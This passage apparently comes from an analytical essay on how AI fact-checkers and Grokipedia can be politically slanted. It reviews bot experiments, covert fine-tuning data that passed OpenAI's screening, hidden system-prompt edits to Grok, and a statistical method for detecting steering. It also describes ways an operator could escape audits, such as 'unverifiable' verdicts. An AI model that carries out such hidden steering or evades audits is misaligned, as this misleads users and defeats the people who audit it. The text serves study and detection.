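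The supply of reliable pages seems to matter in both cases. Huo describes a working paper by Wack, who found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This is often the case in local politics. If the challenger's supporters in Port Ellery ran the only site that covered the crime figures in detail, even a system with a fair model and fair instructions could repeat their choice of statistics.

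## Experiments with fact-checkers given a political side

An operator can also deliberately bias a corrective system. In two experiments with 705 American adults, He and colleagues tested this with one fact-checking bot they had made left-leaning and another they had made right-leaning. Their results support the third premise, that people change their minds even when the system is wrong, much more strongly than the second, that whoever controls a system can make it serve a side.

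### One model with two political sides

Both bots used the same model, GPT 5.1. The researchers used AllSides, a company that sorts American outlets by their politics, to help choose which news sites each bot could search. The left bot's sites included The Guardian, MSNBC and Mother Jones, and the right bot's included Fox News, Breitbart and Newsmax. In the system prompts, the researchers told each bot to reflect its side's ideology and convey its principles, so that users could work out its political leaning.

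The other instructions were the same for both. Each bot had to open with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, stay under 300 words, cite at least three sources from its list, and end with a follow-up question. If possible, it also had to cite one or two fact-checking sites, such as Snopes or Reuters Fact Check.

He and colleagues collected 200 recent political headlines, half of them false, to build a balanced set. They asked 356 other people how good each headline would be for Democrats or Republicans if it were true, and dropped the 43 that favoured neither party. They then drew 33 true and 33 false headlines favouring each side from the rest.

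Participants rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale, from "completely distrust" to "completely trust". They then asked a bot at least one question about each headline and rated the headline again. In one experiment, 412 people used both bots in random order, for four headlines each. In the other, 293 people chose a bot and used it for all eight. The researchers didn't describe either bot as liberal or conservative, but they listed some of each bot's outlets, and coloured badges marked each citation as left or right. Most participants recognised the bots' politics.

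### Wrong verdicts also changed people's trust

Both bots rated most headlines correctly. Depending on the experiment, the left bot was correct on 90% to 91% of false headlines and 88% to 91% of true ones, and the right bot was correct on 85% to 91% of false headlines and 80% to 86% of true ones.

The right bot therefore failed to confirm 14 to 20 of every 100 true headlines, compared with 9 to 12 for the left bot. These rates combine headlines that favour either party, so they don't show whether the right bot failed mostly on headlines that favoured Democrats, which would be political bias, or whether its sources were less useful for every kind of headline.

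The table gives the average change in trust, in points on the five-point scale.

| Headline | Bot's verdict | Researchers assigned the bots | Participants chose a bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

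When a bot wrongly rejected a true headline, participants' trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose after a correct verdict. Wrong verdicts misled participants less about false headlines, raising their trust by less than half a point.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of a tilt's effect. With assigned bots, trust in a true headline was 1.89 points lower after a wrong verdict than after a correct one (0.93 + 0.96). Suppose a checker has a false alarm rate of 5% for party A and 10% for party B, as in the earlier worked example, and users react as they did here. The extra mistakes would lower average trust in B's true posts by only about 0.09 of a point (5% of 1.89). But trust in each wrongly rejected post would be almost two points lower, so an operator could do more damage by choosing to reject the true posts that matter most, such as an accurate report about Mayor Hale in the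 week before the vote.

The figures for wrong verdicts are less certain than those for correct ones. The bots made few mistakes and usually gave the same verdict on the same headline, so the averages for wrong verdicts depend on a small number of headlines. People may have found some of those headlines doubtful anyway. The experiments also had no group that rated the headlines twice without a bot, so some of the change in ratings could come from seeing the headlines a second time.

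### Political match mattered little

Participants followed bots from the other political side almost as readily as bots from their own. Trust in true headlines rose more when the bot's politics matched the participant's, but the difference was negligible. If you picked one change in trust at random from each group, the matching group's would be larger only 11 percentage points more often than smaller.

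The match between a bot's politics and the participant's mattered more when the headline was far from the participant's politics, as when a bot correctly tells a conservative that a headline favourable to Democrats is true. In the experiment with assigned bots, trust rose less in such cases if the participant saw the bot as politically distant than if the bot seemed more moderate. The researchers found no such pattern for false headlines. An operator who hopes to persuade opponents therefore has some reason to make a bot look moderate, which would also make a tilt harder to notice.

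Corrections also seem to work when the fact-checker is openly partisan. *Partisan Fact-Checkers’ Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals’ Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) reports that warnings from such fact-checkers reduced belief in false political claims without a backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the false belief.

Politics had a much larger influence on which bot people chose. When He and colleagues let participants choose, 88.8% of liberals picked the left bot and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right one. The left bot also attracted 75.4% of moderates and more than a third of conservatives. A slanted bot might therefore mostly reach people who already agree with it, but it could also reach many who don't share its politics. The menu gave examples of each bot's outlets, and different examples might have changed these shares.

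### Do conservatives trust AI fact-checks less?

Other researchers have compared AI with human fact-checkers and found larger political differences. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* describes two experiments with 370 social media users in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants saw true and false posts about subjects such as vaccines, immigration and taxes. The researchers varied whether an AI system, a person or nobody had checked the post, and whether its source had a high or low reputation. AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and often gave more weight to the source's reputation.

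Progressives can respond more strongly to AI than to people even if, as He and colleagues found, both sides follow a bot from the opposing camp. Their study gave everyone an AI system and varied its politics. It also found small differences between the groups. After correct verdicts, conservatives still trusted true headlines from fact-checking sites less than liberals did, possibly because many conservatives distrust sites such as Snopes, which the bots had to cite when they could.

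A study of Republicans is harder to reconcile with the Colorado result. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, showed 1,450 Republicans invented posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, most of which were false. AI labels reduced reactions, reposts and comments on false posts more than labels from independent fact-checkers, which had no reliable effect. Overall, though, fact-checking labels lowered engagement with misleading posts by only 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%.

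The two studies measured different things, belief and sharing, and people may stop sharing a claim they still believe or share one they doubt. The Colorado experiments used news from 2020 and 2022, when few people had used a chatbot, and Republicans may have become more comfortable with AI since then. Hegemann notes that in a 2020 study, AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information. She recruited only Republicans, so she couldn't test whether Democrats respond more strongly.

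Researchers at Penn State found that participants assumed AI fact-checkers were objective and accurate but distrusted them for lacking human judgement, and that these views offset each other. A small change in the audience or the design could therefore decide whether AI or a person seems more trustworthy. A product's reputation can also matter, as Grok's did in the experiment by Renault and colleagues. The bots that He and colleagues built had no public reputation, so their experiments may understate how much politics affects trust in a well-known product.

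### An early warning about wrong and uncertain verdicts

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024), first posted in 2023, had a much less encouraging result. The researchers showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines. Half of the headlines were true; half favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans. One group saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, another could choose whether to see them, a third saw fact-checks by people, and a control group saw only the headlines. Part of each group judged whether the headlines were accurate, and the rest said whether they would share them.

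Discernment is the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false ones they believe. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points. Compulsory ChatGPT fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points, a change small enough to be due to chance.

ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines and gave uncertain answers on the other two. But it confirmed only three of the 20 true ones, called four false and gave uncertain answers on 13. Its failure to confirm most true headlines explains much of the result, because the human fact-checks had helped mainly by raising belief in true headlines, by 15.6 points.

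When ChatGPT mistakenly called true headlines false, belief in them was 12.8 points lower than in the control group, which judged the same headlines without a verdict. This comparison supports the third premise more directly than the corresponding figure from He and colleagues, although it comes from only four headlines.

ChatGPT's uncertain answers also did harm, making participants 9.1 points more likely to believe the two false headlines it was unsure about. In these answers it often described a claim as possible but added that it had no information either way, which some readers may have taken as mild support. In the experiments by He and colleagues, an "unverifiable" verdict lowered trust in false headlines, but it raised trust in true headlines in one experiment and lowered it in the other. An operator could exploit such verdicts by having a bot in Port Ellery rate the challenger's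 accurate claims "unverifiable" and confirm Hale's. The bot would never call a true claim false, so an audit that counted only those errors would miss the bias.

He and colleagues suggest three reasons why their bots helped people and ChatGPT 3.5 did not. Their bots were set up for fact-checking and had live web search, unlike ChatGPT 3.5. Their headlines were all recent, while the age of the earlier ones varied widely. Their participants could also question the bot, whereas the earlier participants only saw screenshots of its answers. The difference in accuracy probably matters most, since even the right-leaning bot confirmed at least 80% of true headlines and ChatGPT 3.5 confirmed 15%. The two studies agree on what happens after a wrong verdict, but they summarise their results differently. An average over all headlines, like the one for discernment, combines the effects of correct, wrong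 and uncertain verdicts, while the table above separates them.

### The published fact-checks behind the bots' accuracy

The accuracy of the two partisan bots is the main obstacle to using these experiments to test the second premise. He et al. took every false headline from sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, so professionals had already published verdicts on all of them, as they had on 38% of the true headlines. The bots had to cite fact-checking sites if possible. For most headlines, they could look up the answer instead of working it out from partisan news.

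In the 2025 test by DeVerna and colleagues, standard models had macro F1 scores of only about 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1 on their own, but up to 0.90 when given PolitiFact's summaries. Models can also find PolitiFact's work through ordinary web search. GPT-4o's search version linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers. Newer models know more, but their training cannot cover an event that happened last week.

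Another experiment suggests that a slanted search does not necessarily produce a slanted verdict. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, used a system in which Llama 3.1 writes an imaginary fact-checking article and then searches for passages that resemble it. They told the model to write one article supporting each claim, one refuting it and one giving both sides, and ran a separate search for each version. Only 42% of all the documents found by the supporting and refuting searches appeared in both sets, but the final verdicts remained largely stable.

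This is evidence that a slant early in the process doesn't always carry through to the end. It has the same limitation as the experiments with partisan bots, though, because all three searches drew on one fixed collection of text from fact-checking sites. The slant was also for or against a claim, not a party. The model sometimes refused to write in support of claims it treated as false, so the researchers couldn't always produce the slant they wanted.

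These results suggest that partisan instructions have a limited effect on verdicts when a system can consult good fact-checks. They don't show what happens when an operator removes that access, which takes no special skill, or when no fact-check exists. National fact-checkers would probably never examine Port Ellery's crime figures, so a bot there would have only the outlets on its list. Researchers could test this case by running the same two bots without fact-checking sites, on new claims that a politically balanced panel had judged, and comparing the false alarm rates for each party.

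A partisan operator could plausibly defend removing the fact-checkers as a way to reduce bias. DeVerna and colleagues found that the sources cited by the GPT search models were mostly rated highly reliable but leaned left. They measured a site's lean by which party's supporters share it, as Yang and Menczer did, and PolitiFact scored −0.3, on the Democratic side. The pattern remained when they left PolitiFact out. These scores describe the sites' audiences and don't show that their verdicts are wrong.

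He and colleagues also measured only how much people trusted each headline. A left or right bot could give a correct verdict but add background that changes what a reader thinks of a party, and the trust ratings wouldn't show that change.

### Changing the model itself

An operator can also fine-tune the underlying model, which a list of sites and a system prompt don't change. Several researchers have shown that fine-tuning can move a model's opinions to either political side with few resources.

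*Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023) describes an early example, RightWingGPT, which Rozado made from one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models. He used 354 short answers to political test questions and 224 longer answers, then had another model reword the questions to enlarge the set. The computing cost less than $300. The new model consistently gave right-of-centre answers on political tests that were not in its training data. *The political preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) reported that modest amounts of politically aligned data could move models to chosen positions on the political spectrum. Training a later pair, LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT, cost about $2,000 in total, according to *How Chatbots became Political*. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) combined four measures of political lean and found this pair more extreme than any other model tested.

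The method also works on open models, which anyone can download and change without the developer's knowledge. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on a single graphics processor. They drew 9,000 right-leaning examples from Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, and 11,000 left-leaning ones from Reddit. They also made smaller sets of 2,800 and 2,300 examples that paired an answer from the desired side with an opposing one. The models moved in the intended direction, but the tests were fairly crude. GPT-4 scored their answers to a few questions about politicians and ideology, and the models took an online political quiz.

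Anyone who inspected these training sets would see their purpose, but a more recent experiment used data whose purpose would be much harder to recognise. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 answers to economics questions, written in dry academic prose. Every answer was factually defensible and none mentioned a party or politician, but one version of the set favoured free markets and another left-leaning economics. Both versions passed OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data.

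The models' answers then shifted on subjects outside the training, including criminal justice and the environment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was 0.19 to the right or 0.17 to the left. Fifty examples of workplace advice that emphasised diversity produced a leftward shift of 0.15. Scores on a mathematics test stayed within one percentage point of the original, so a check of general ability wouldn't reveal the change. A company could cause such a shift by accident while adapting a model to its business, and someone who did it deliberately could use the same data and claim to have the same purpose.

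The size of the effect varied considerably. Gemma-3, an open model from Google, shifted only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. Adding an equal amount of ordinary training data roughly halved the leftward shift in GPT-4.1 and removed most of the rightward one. An AI judge scored most of the answers. But other models gave nearly the same scores, and a test with fixed choices showed the same pattern.

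All these political experiments measured opinions, and a model with partisan opinions could still give accurate verdicts, especially with good fact-checks to consult. The closest evidence about correction comes from a separate test by Graham and colleagues on food safety. They rewrote 100 scientifically accurate answers in the style of a wellness magazine, keeping the content the same. Although the answers were accurate, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on them lowered its average score for pushing back against users who described dangerous delusions from 0.74 to 0.58. A political version of this test would measure whether a model trained on market-friendly economics becomes less likely to challenge false claims that help Republicans, and whether one trained on the left-leaning answers becomes less likely to challenge those that help Democrats.

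## Grok, Grokipedia and other products sold as a cure for bias

Several owners of AI products have promised to correct bias in rival chatbots, in Wikipedia or in their own newspaper. Unlike the bots that He and colleagues built, these products have real audiences, and their owners decide how much outsiders can see. The products therefore provide evidence about the second premise, that whoever controls a system can make it favour a side, and the fourth, that users and auditors often cannot see the bias.

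### The changes to Grok's instructions in 2025

Musk has accused OpenAI of building "woke AI" and promotes Grok as a "maximally truth-seeking" alternative, according to Nolan (2025) in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. He has also blamed the internet, writing that it contains far more left-wing than right-wing nonsense because the right writes less (post reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*).

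In February 2025, users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added it without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed it as soon as people pointed it out. Grok could still answer questions about the two men, but without using sources that said they spread misinformation. One employee had been able to protect two politically powerful people by adding a line to the prompt, and users caught it because xAI let them read the prompt.

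Removing the line did not bring back the old answers. In tests that April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had stayed the same. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that xAI may have used fine-tuning or some other control, but a routine model update or different search results could also have changed the answers. Outsiders can't tell which, because the system prompt doesn't show how the model was trained. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked xAI to disclose its other controls too.

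On 14 May, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog. Musk has repeatedly promoted the claim, but the South African government says there is no evidence that white people face persecution, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (2025). xAI said that somebody had bypassed its review process and told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. WSVN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted white genocide mentions* reports that the company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok around the clock.

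The promise did not cover the altered prompt that had caused the South Africa replies. Kröger and Barkett (2025) could not use that prompt in *Don't Change My View*, their research on hidden steering, because it was not public. Without it, a second incident also remains unexplained. The day after the South Africa replies, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that the altered prompt had told Grok to distrust mainstream accounts in general, but the evidence for that wording is Grok's own description of its instructions, which it could have invented.

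In July, xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and users complained of a shift to the right, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported on 8 July in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. The instruction doesn't mention a party, but DeVerna and colleagues found that the sources cited by GPT search models leaned left. If Grok draws on similar outlets, a general distrust of the media would probably help the right.

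The other change was an accident, according to xAI. Late on 7 July, an update brought back some old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). During that time Grok published antisemitic posts, some of which praised Hitler. xAI blamed three of the instructions, which Willison (2025) reproduces: not to worry about offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On this account, Grok was mostly imitating extremists who wrote to it. xAI removed the old code and published the new prompt.

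The February and May changes are the best evidence for the second premise, because each altered Grok's answers on a particular political subject. The instruction about the media is weaker evidence, because the evidence that it affected answers comes from users' complaints. The antisemitic posts were mainly a loss of control, although the line about political correctness was partly political. In each case, the explanation of who acted and why comes from xAI itself.

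Many of Grok's other mistakes had no clear political direction. In June 2025, X users asked it about an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* counted 312 replies from Grok. Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of the replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Others denied it, sometimes within the same minute, or placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Grok became more accurate once it could cite the note.

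Some evidence also suggests that an owner cannot easily change a model's whole outlook. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that Grok's answers often contradicted Musk's opinions, including on immigration and transgender issues. In the data that Renault and colleagues collected from February to September 2025, a period that covers all these incidents, Grok still rated Republicans' posts as inaccurate more often than Democrats'. The record supports the narrower claim that a company can, in an afternoon, change its model's answers about a chosen person or event.

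### Musk's case against Wikipedia

Musk objects mainly to Wikipedia's sources. Wikipedia's neutrality policy calls for a proportional summary of the best available sources, as Tech Policy Press' *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again* explains. Musk argues that Wikipedia becomes an extension of "legacy media propaganda" by treating it as a valid source. For example, according to Quillette (2026), editors may cite The Guardian, a left-leaning British newspaper, but with few exceptions may not cite the right-leaning Daily Mail.

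Research gives some support to a milder version of this complaint. Rozado found that Wikipedia's articles are somewhat more negative about public figures on the right than about those on the left. Like unequal totals of flags, this difference doesn't prove bias, because public figures on each side may have acted differently.

xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Musk promised that it would exceed Wikipedia "by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy". PolitiFact found that many of the articles were copied almost entirely from Wikipedia and that the sourcing was often faulty where they differed (Tuquero (2025)).

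A larger study, *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025), found the same division after matching 17,790 of Wikipedia's most-edited articles with their Grokipedia counterparts. One group of Grokipedia articles stayed close to Wikipedia, and another differed sharply. The sources cited in the second group were further to the right than Wikipedia's, especially in articles on religion and history, but still leaned left overall. Yasseri and Mohammadi suspect a deliberate decision by Grokipedia's creators but say they cannot check this without the prompts.

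### Whose authority Grokipedia accepts

The encyclopedias also differ in the kinds of institution they rely on, which political ratings of outlets don't measure. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) first compared 72 pairs of articles, and a revision in October 2026 extended the comparison to 1,000 pairs. An LLM sorted almost 600,000 citations into eight types of source.

Grokipedia cited less journalism than Wikipedia (30.9% of citations against 43.5%) and less academic work (about 10% against about 27%). Charities, campaign groups and think tanks made up 2.7 times as large a share of its citations as of Wikipedia's, and user-generated content, such as personal blogs and forum comments, made up 4.9 times as large a share. It also cited governments, companies and opinion pieces more. In articles on history and society, official sources made up 17% of its citations, against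 9% on Wikipedia.

None of these categories belongs to a party, so the figures don't show a partisan lean, but they do suggest that incumbents benefit. An article on crime in Port Ellery written this way would probably quote the mayor's press office more and criminologists less. That would help Hale while Hale was in office, and the challenger after taking over.

The classification is least reliable at distinguishing news from opinion. Two human coders agreed on only 30% of a sample of 50 citations that two LLMs had labelled differently, but on 90% of the citations that the models had labelled the same way, so the large differences are probably real.

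Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* found that 6.0% of Grokipedia's citations led to sites that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable or have banned, twice the share on Wikipedia. Musk would object that the editors' judgments are what he disputes. That is a fair reply about the Daily Mail, but much less convincing about the white nationalist forum Stormfront, which Grokipedia cited 42 times.

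Some of the resulting errors are politically slanted. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta describes her own entry, which originally made the false claim that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. The claim came from political opponents of the team's research on misinformation.

### Audits of politicians' biographies

Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, tested whether the two encyclopedias treat politicians neutrally. In March 2026, they collected both encyclopedias' biographies of 1,394 people from around the world who had served in government between 2016 and 2023. They classified the politicians' ideology using experts' ratings of their parties on nine subjects, such as economic policy, immigration and LGBT equality. Four LLMs rated every article on a five-point scale from "strongly biased against" to "strongly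 biased in favor". The table gives the share of articles that each LLM rated neutral.

| Judge | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| Grok | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek | 84.2% | 89.7% |

All four judges, including Grok, which had written Grokipedia, found it less neutral than Wikipedia. When a judge found bias, it more often favoured the politician. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties. For each standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) that a party was further right, the rating rose by 0.22 points, roughly as if 22 articles in every 100 had moved up one step. For each standard deviation of a party's support for LGBT equality, its politicians' articles were rated 0.10 points lower on Grokipedia and 0.08 points higher on Wikipedia. Wikipedia showed no significant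 economic lean. The parties' positions explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% in Wikipedia's.

The study's main weakness is its use of LLMs as judges. They gave the same article identical ratings only 24% of the time, mainly because Claude found bias much more often than the others did. Vlahos and colleagues also did not compare the ratings with those of human readers. Most studies place leading LLMs left of centre, with mixed results for Grok. If the judges all lean left, they may flag praise for a right-wing minister as bias but not equal praise for a liberal one. That would exaggerate Grokipedia's lean and understate Wikipedia's.

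Another objection is that the researchers based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's policy. When they repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles without the definition, 86% of the ratings stayed the same, so its wording is unlikely to explain the results. But LLMs are trained on Wikipedia and might rate its style as neutral without any instruction to do so.

In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) compared 1,614 biographies of American politicians on Wikipedia and Grokipedia in November 2026. Rather than ask chatbots for an opinion about a whole article, they used a small classifier that estimates, sentence by sentence, whether the author supports conservatives or liberals. For example, both sites mention an abortion law that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed in 2019. Wikipedia simply reports the signing, while Grokipedia introduces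 him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier gave almost no chance that the author of Wikipedia's sentence supports conservatives, but was nearly certain that the author of Grokipedia's does.

In an earlier snapshot from February, 89% of Republicans' biographies were further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, compared with 53% of Democrats'. The average Democrat's biography had almost the same slant on both sites. To explain the difference, Koch and Posztos used a score based on votes in Congress, which runs from about −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). As members' scores rose, the apparent politics of their biographies' author moved right about twice as fast on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum rather than favouring a party.

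The study's equation complicates that conclusion. The shift from Wikipedia to Grokipedia is 0.067 to the right, plus 0.227 times the politician's score. A Republican at +0.3 therefore moves 0.135 to the right. For a Democrat at −0.3 the two terms almost cancel, and only politicians more liberal than that move left. Grokipedia therefore spreads the scores further apart and also shifts the spectrum to the right. That rightward shift could be a bias or a correction, depending on whether Wikipedia was neutral to begin with, which the study doesn't measure.

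The classifier also cannot distinguish taking a politician's side from describing the politician's views. DeWine has long opposed abortion, and the classifier will rate an article as more partisan if it says more about such positions. This may also be why the two audits differ. Vlahos and colleagues assessed whether an article portrayed its subject favourably, and an article can describe a senator's liberal views at length without doing so.

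Koch and Posztos also looked for favouritism towards Musk's allies. They compared 27 Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 with 31 in similar races where it had not. The shift differed between the two groups by 0.016, which is small enough to be due to chance. This is some evidence against crude favouritism, but with so few politicians, a modest bias could go unnoticed.

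### An encyclopedia that stopped correcting itself

Readers can't edit Grokipedia, but they can suggest changes for Grok to accept or reject. At first, Grok typically took about three minutes to decide. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no decisions after late April. In August, 13,002 suggestions were still waiting. Archived copies of about 480 pages also showed no changes to the text after 24 April. Updates had stopped on politically sensitive pages and on a page about a second-division football club, so the freeze doesn't look like censorship.

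The public record of edits had also become unreliable. A live feed of changes had disappeared by early March. xAI appears to have rewritten much of the encyclopedia on 14 March, after which the log listed many accepted edits as rejected, even where the articles still contained them. The log was therefore no longer a reliable way to check whether Grok accepts corrections from one side more readily.

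Much of Grokipedia's influence is indirect, so few people may notice it. By March 2026 other AI systems, chiefly ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times, compared with about 25 million citations of Wikipedia. An error about a politician in Grokipedia can therefore appear in an answer from a chatbot whose developer had no role in Grokipedia.

### The *Los Angeles Times* and Google's Gemini

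In March 2025 the *Los Angeles Times* added an AI tool called Insights to its opinion pieces. Patrick Soon-Shiong, the paper's owner, said it would offer readers more varied viewpoints. The tool labelled where each piece fell between left and right and listed opposing arguments. Journalists didn't review its text before publication, and readers couldn't see how it had chosen the labels or arguments.

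The tool soon caused a dispute over a column by Gustavo Arellano about the Ku Klux Klan's history in Anaheim, California. Its list of differing views included a note that some local accounts had portrayed the Klan of the 1920s as a response by white Protestants to social change, and not as an explicitly hateful movement. Critics took this as a defence of the Klan, and the newspaper removed it. Arellano replied that the AI was right, because local people had played down the Klan in this way. The note described the accounts accurately, but its place in a list of opposing views made it look like an argument for them. A tool that has to give an opposing view for every column will sometimes present one where none exists.

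In early 2024, Google had made a mistake comparable to the one with Insights, but in another political direction. It had tuned the image generator in its chatbot, Gemini, to show a range of people, so that a request for football players, for example, would not produce only one ethnic group. Gemini then drew Black and Asian people as German soldiers of the Second World War. Google stopped it from generating images of people, and Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained that the company had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

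### Detecting hidden steering from the answers alone

Gemini's soldiers were obviously wrong, and X users noticed the South Africa replies within hours. A slight change of emphasis is much harder to detect, particularly because a chatbot words its answers differently each time. Kröger and Barkett tested a statistical method for finding such changes that needs only the chatbot's answers. Levin and colleagues had developed the method for another purpose.

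An auditor writes several questions on a sensitive topic, asks each one many times, stores the answers, and later asks the same questions again. Software turns every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists in each batch, and calculates how similar the two averages are. It then repeats the calculation many times, each time shuffling the old and new answers to each question between the two batches. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce batches as dissimilar as the real ones, chance is unlikely to explain the difference, and the software reports a change.

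Kröger and Barkett tested a method for detecting altered prompts on three models, using religious and political instructions. Some of the political instructions told the model to believe a particular conspiracy theory and let it influence its answers without mentioning it. They also added a conservative Christian outlook to Grok 4's published system prompt. Across all the experiments, the method detected 444 of 454 altered prompts and raised five false alarms in 196 comparisons where the prompt had not changed.

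The high success rate partly reflects how sensitive the method is. Levin and colleagues found that even spelling mistakes in a prompt can trigger an alarm, so a person still has to work out whether the detected change favours a side. An auditor testing an unchanged chatbot every week would also expect two or three false alarms a year on each topic. Ordinary news could also change the answers of a fact-checker that searches the web.

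The method can also miss steering. It compares a system with its own past, so it wouldn't detect a slant that was there from the start. It also depends on which questions the auditor asks. The February instruction to Grok affected answers about whether Musk and Trump spread misinformation, so questions about abortion or taxes would probably not have revealed it. In Port Ellery, an auditor would have to think to ask about Mayor Hale before the operator changed the prompt.

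## Governments that run corrective systems or set their terms

A mayor like Hale could influence a corrective system without owning an AI company. The city could run its own checker, pay someone else to build one, or refuse to buy any system that fails its definition of neutrality. A government that runs a checker controls every verdict, while one that funds it mainly affects which tools exist. Setting a purchasing standard leaves the verdicts to companies but gives them a reason to avoid answers that officials dislike.

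### State-aligned fact-checkers in Russia and elsewhere

*Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (Asmolov, 2026) describes how authoritarian governments have adopted the language and methods of fact-checking. In Russia, a state-backed project called War on Fakes and related Telegram channels endorse claims that fit the official account and dismiss opposing claims as manipulation. Other Russian projects recruit the public. During the pandemic, Coronafake asked users to report news that contradicted official accounts, such as the death toll. Lapsha.Media lets people share their analysis of supposed fakes.

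A government-linked fact-checker can favour the government without publishing a false verdict. Fact-checkers associated with the Iranian government pointed to AI-modified images of protests and presented them as evidence that the protests were staged. An audit of verdicts would find no error in the statement that the images were modified. The bias comes from choosing those images and drawing a conclusion they don't support.

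Russia also sponsors the Global Fact-Checking Network. Andrey Kondrashov, head of the Russian state news agency TASS, told a media forum in Beijing that the network uses AI to identify false information and its sources. Asmolov treats Kondrashov's claim as a statement of intent, not independent evidence that the systems work. The Russian projects therefore show that a state can run partisan fact-checkers, but not that Russia already uses AI to run them effectively.

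The evidence about chatbots is better. Journalists found that the Russian LLMs GigaChat and YandexGPT heavily censored topics related to the war in Ukraine and to Chinese domestic politics. They often refused to answer, citing temporary restrictions or neutrality. Chinese models restricted discussion of Russian politics and tended to repeat official narratives more directly, although DeepSeek often replied that sensitive Chinese topics were beyond its scope.

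A refusal, like an "unverifiable" verdict, can help a government by leaving an official claim about the war unchallenged. A refusal on grounds of neutrality may even look fair.

Asmolov calls this evidence partial. It doesn't show whether officials ordered each restriction, developers added it as a precaution, or the models learned it from censored text. Censored text could also affect models built elsewhere, since American LLMs have given distorted answers to political questions asked in Chinese.

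He expects national models to make the problem worse. Russia, China and other BRICS countries have called for "sovereign" AI to counter Western dominance, and the Russian government has begun drafting a ban on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. People who could use only domestic models would find ideological bias harder to notice because they couldn't compare the answers with a foreign system's.

As a remedy, Asmolov proposes that AI systems present competing interpretations instead of ruling on what is true. An answer could separate verifiable facts from contested interpretations and underlying assumptions, or simulate a debate between recognisable viewpoints. In Port Ellery, the first kind of answer would list the 30% rise in recorded crime and the new counting rule as facts, and Hale's responsibility for the rise as a contested interpretation. Asmolov argues that authoritarian governments would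 find such a system harder to exploit because it doesn't try to settle the question.

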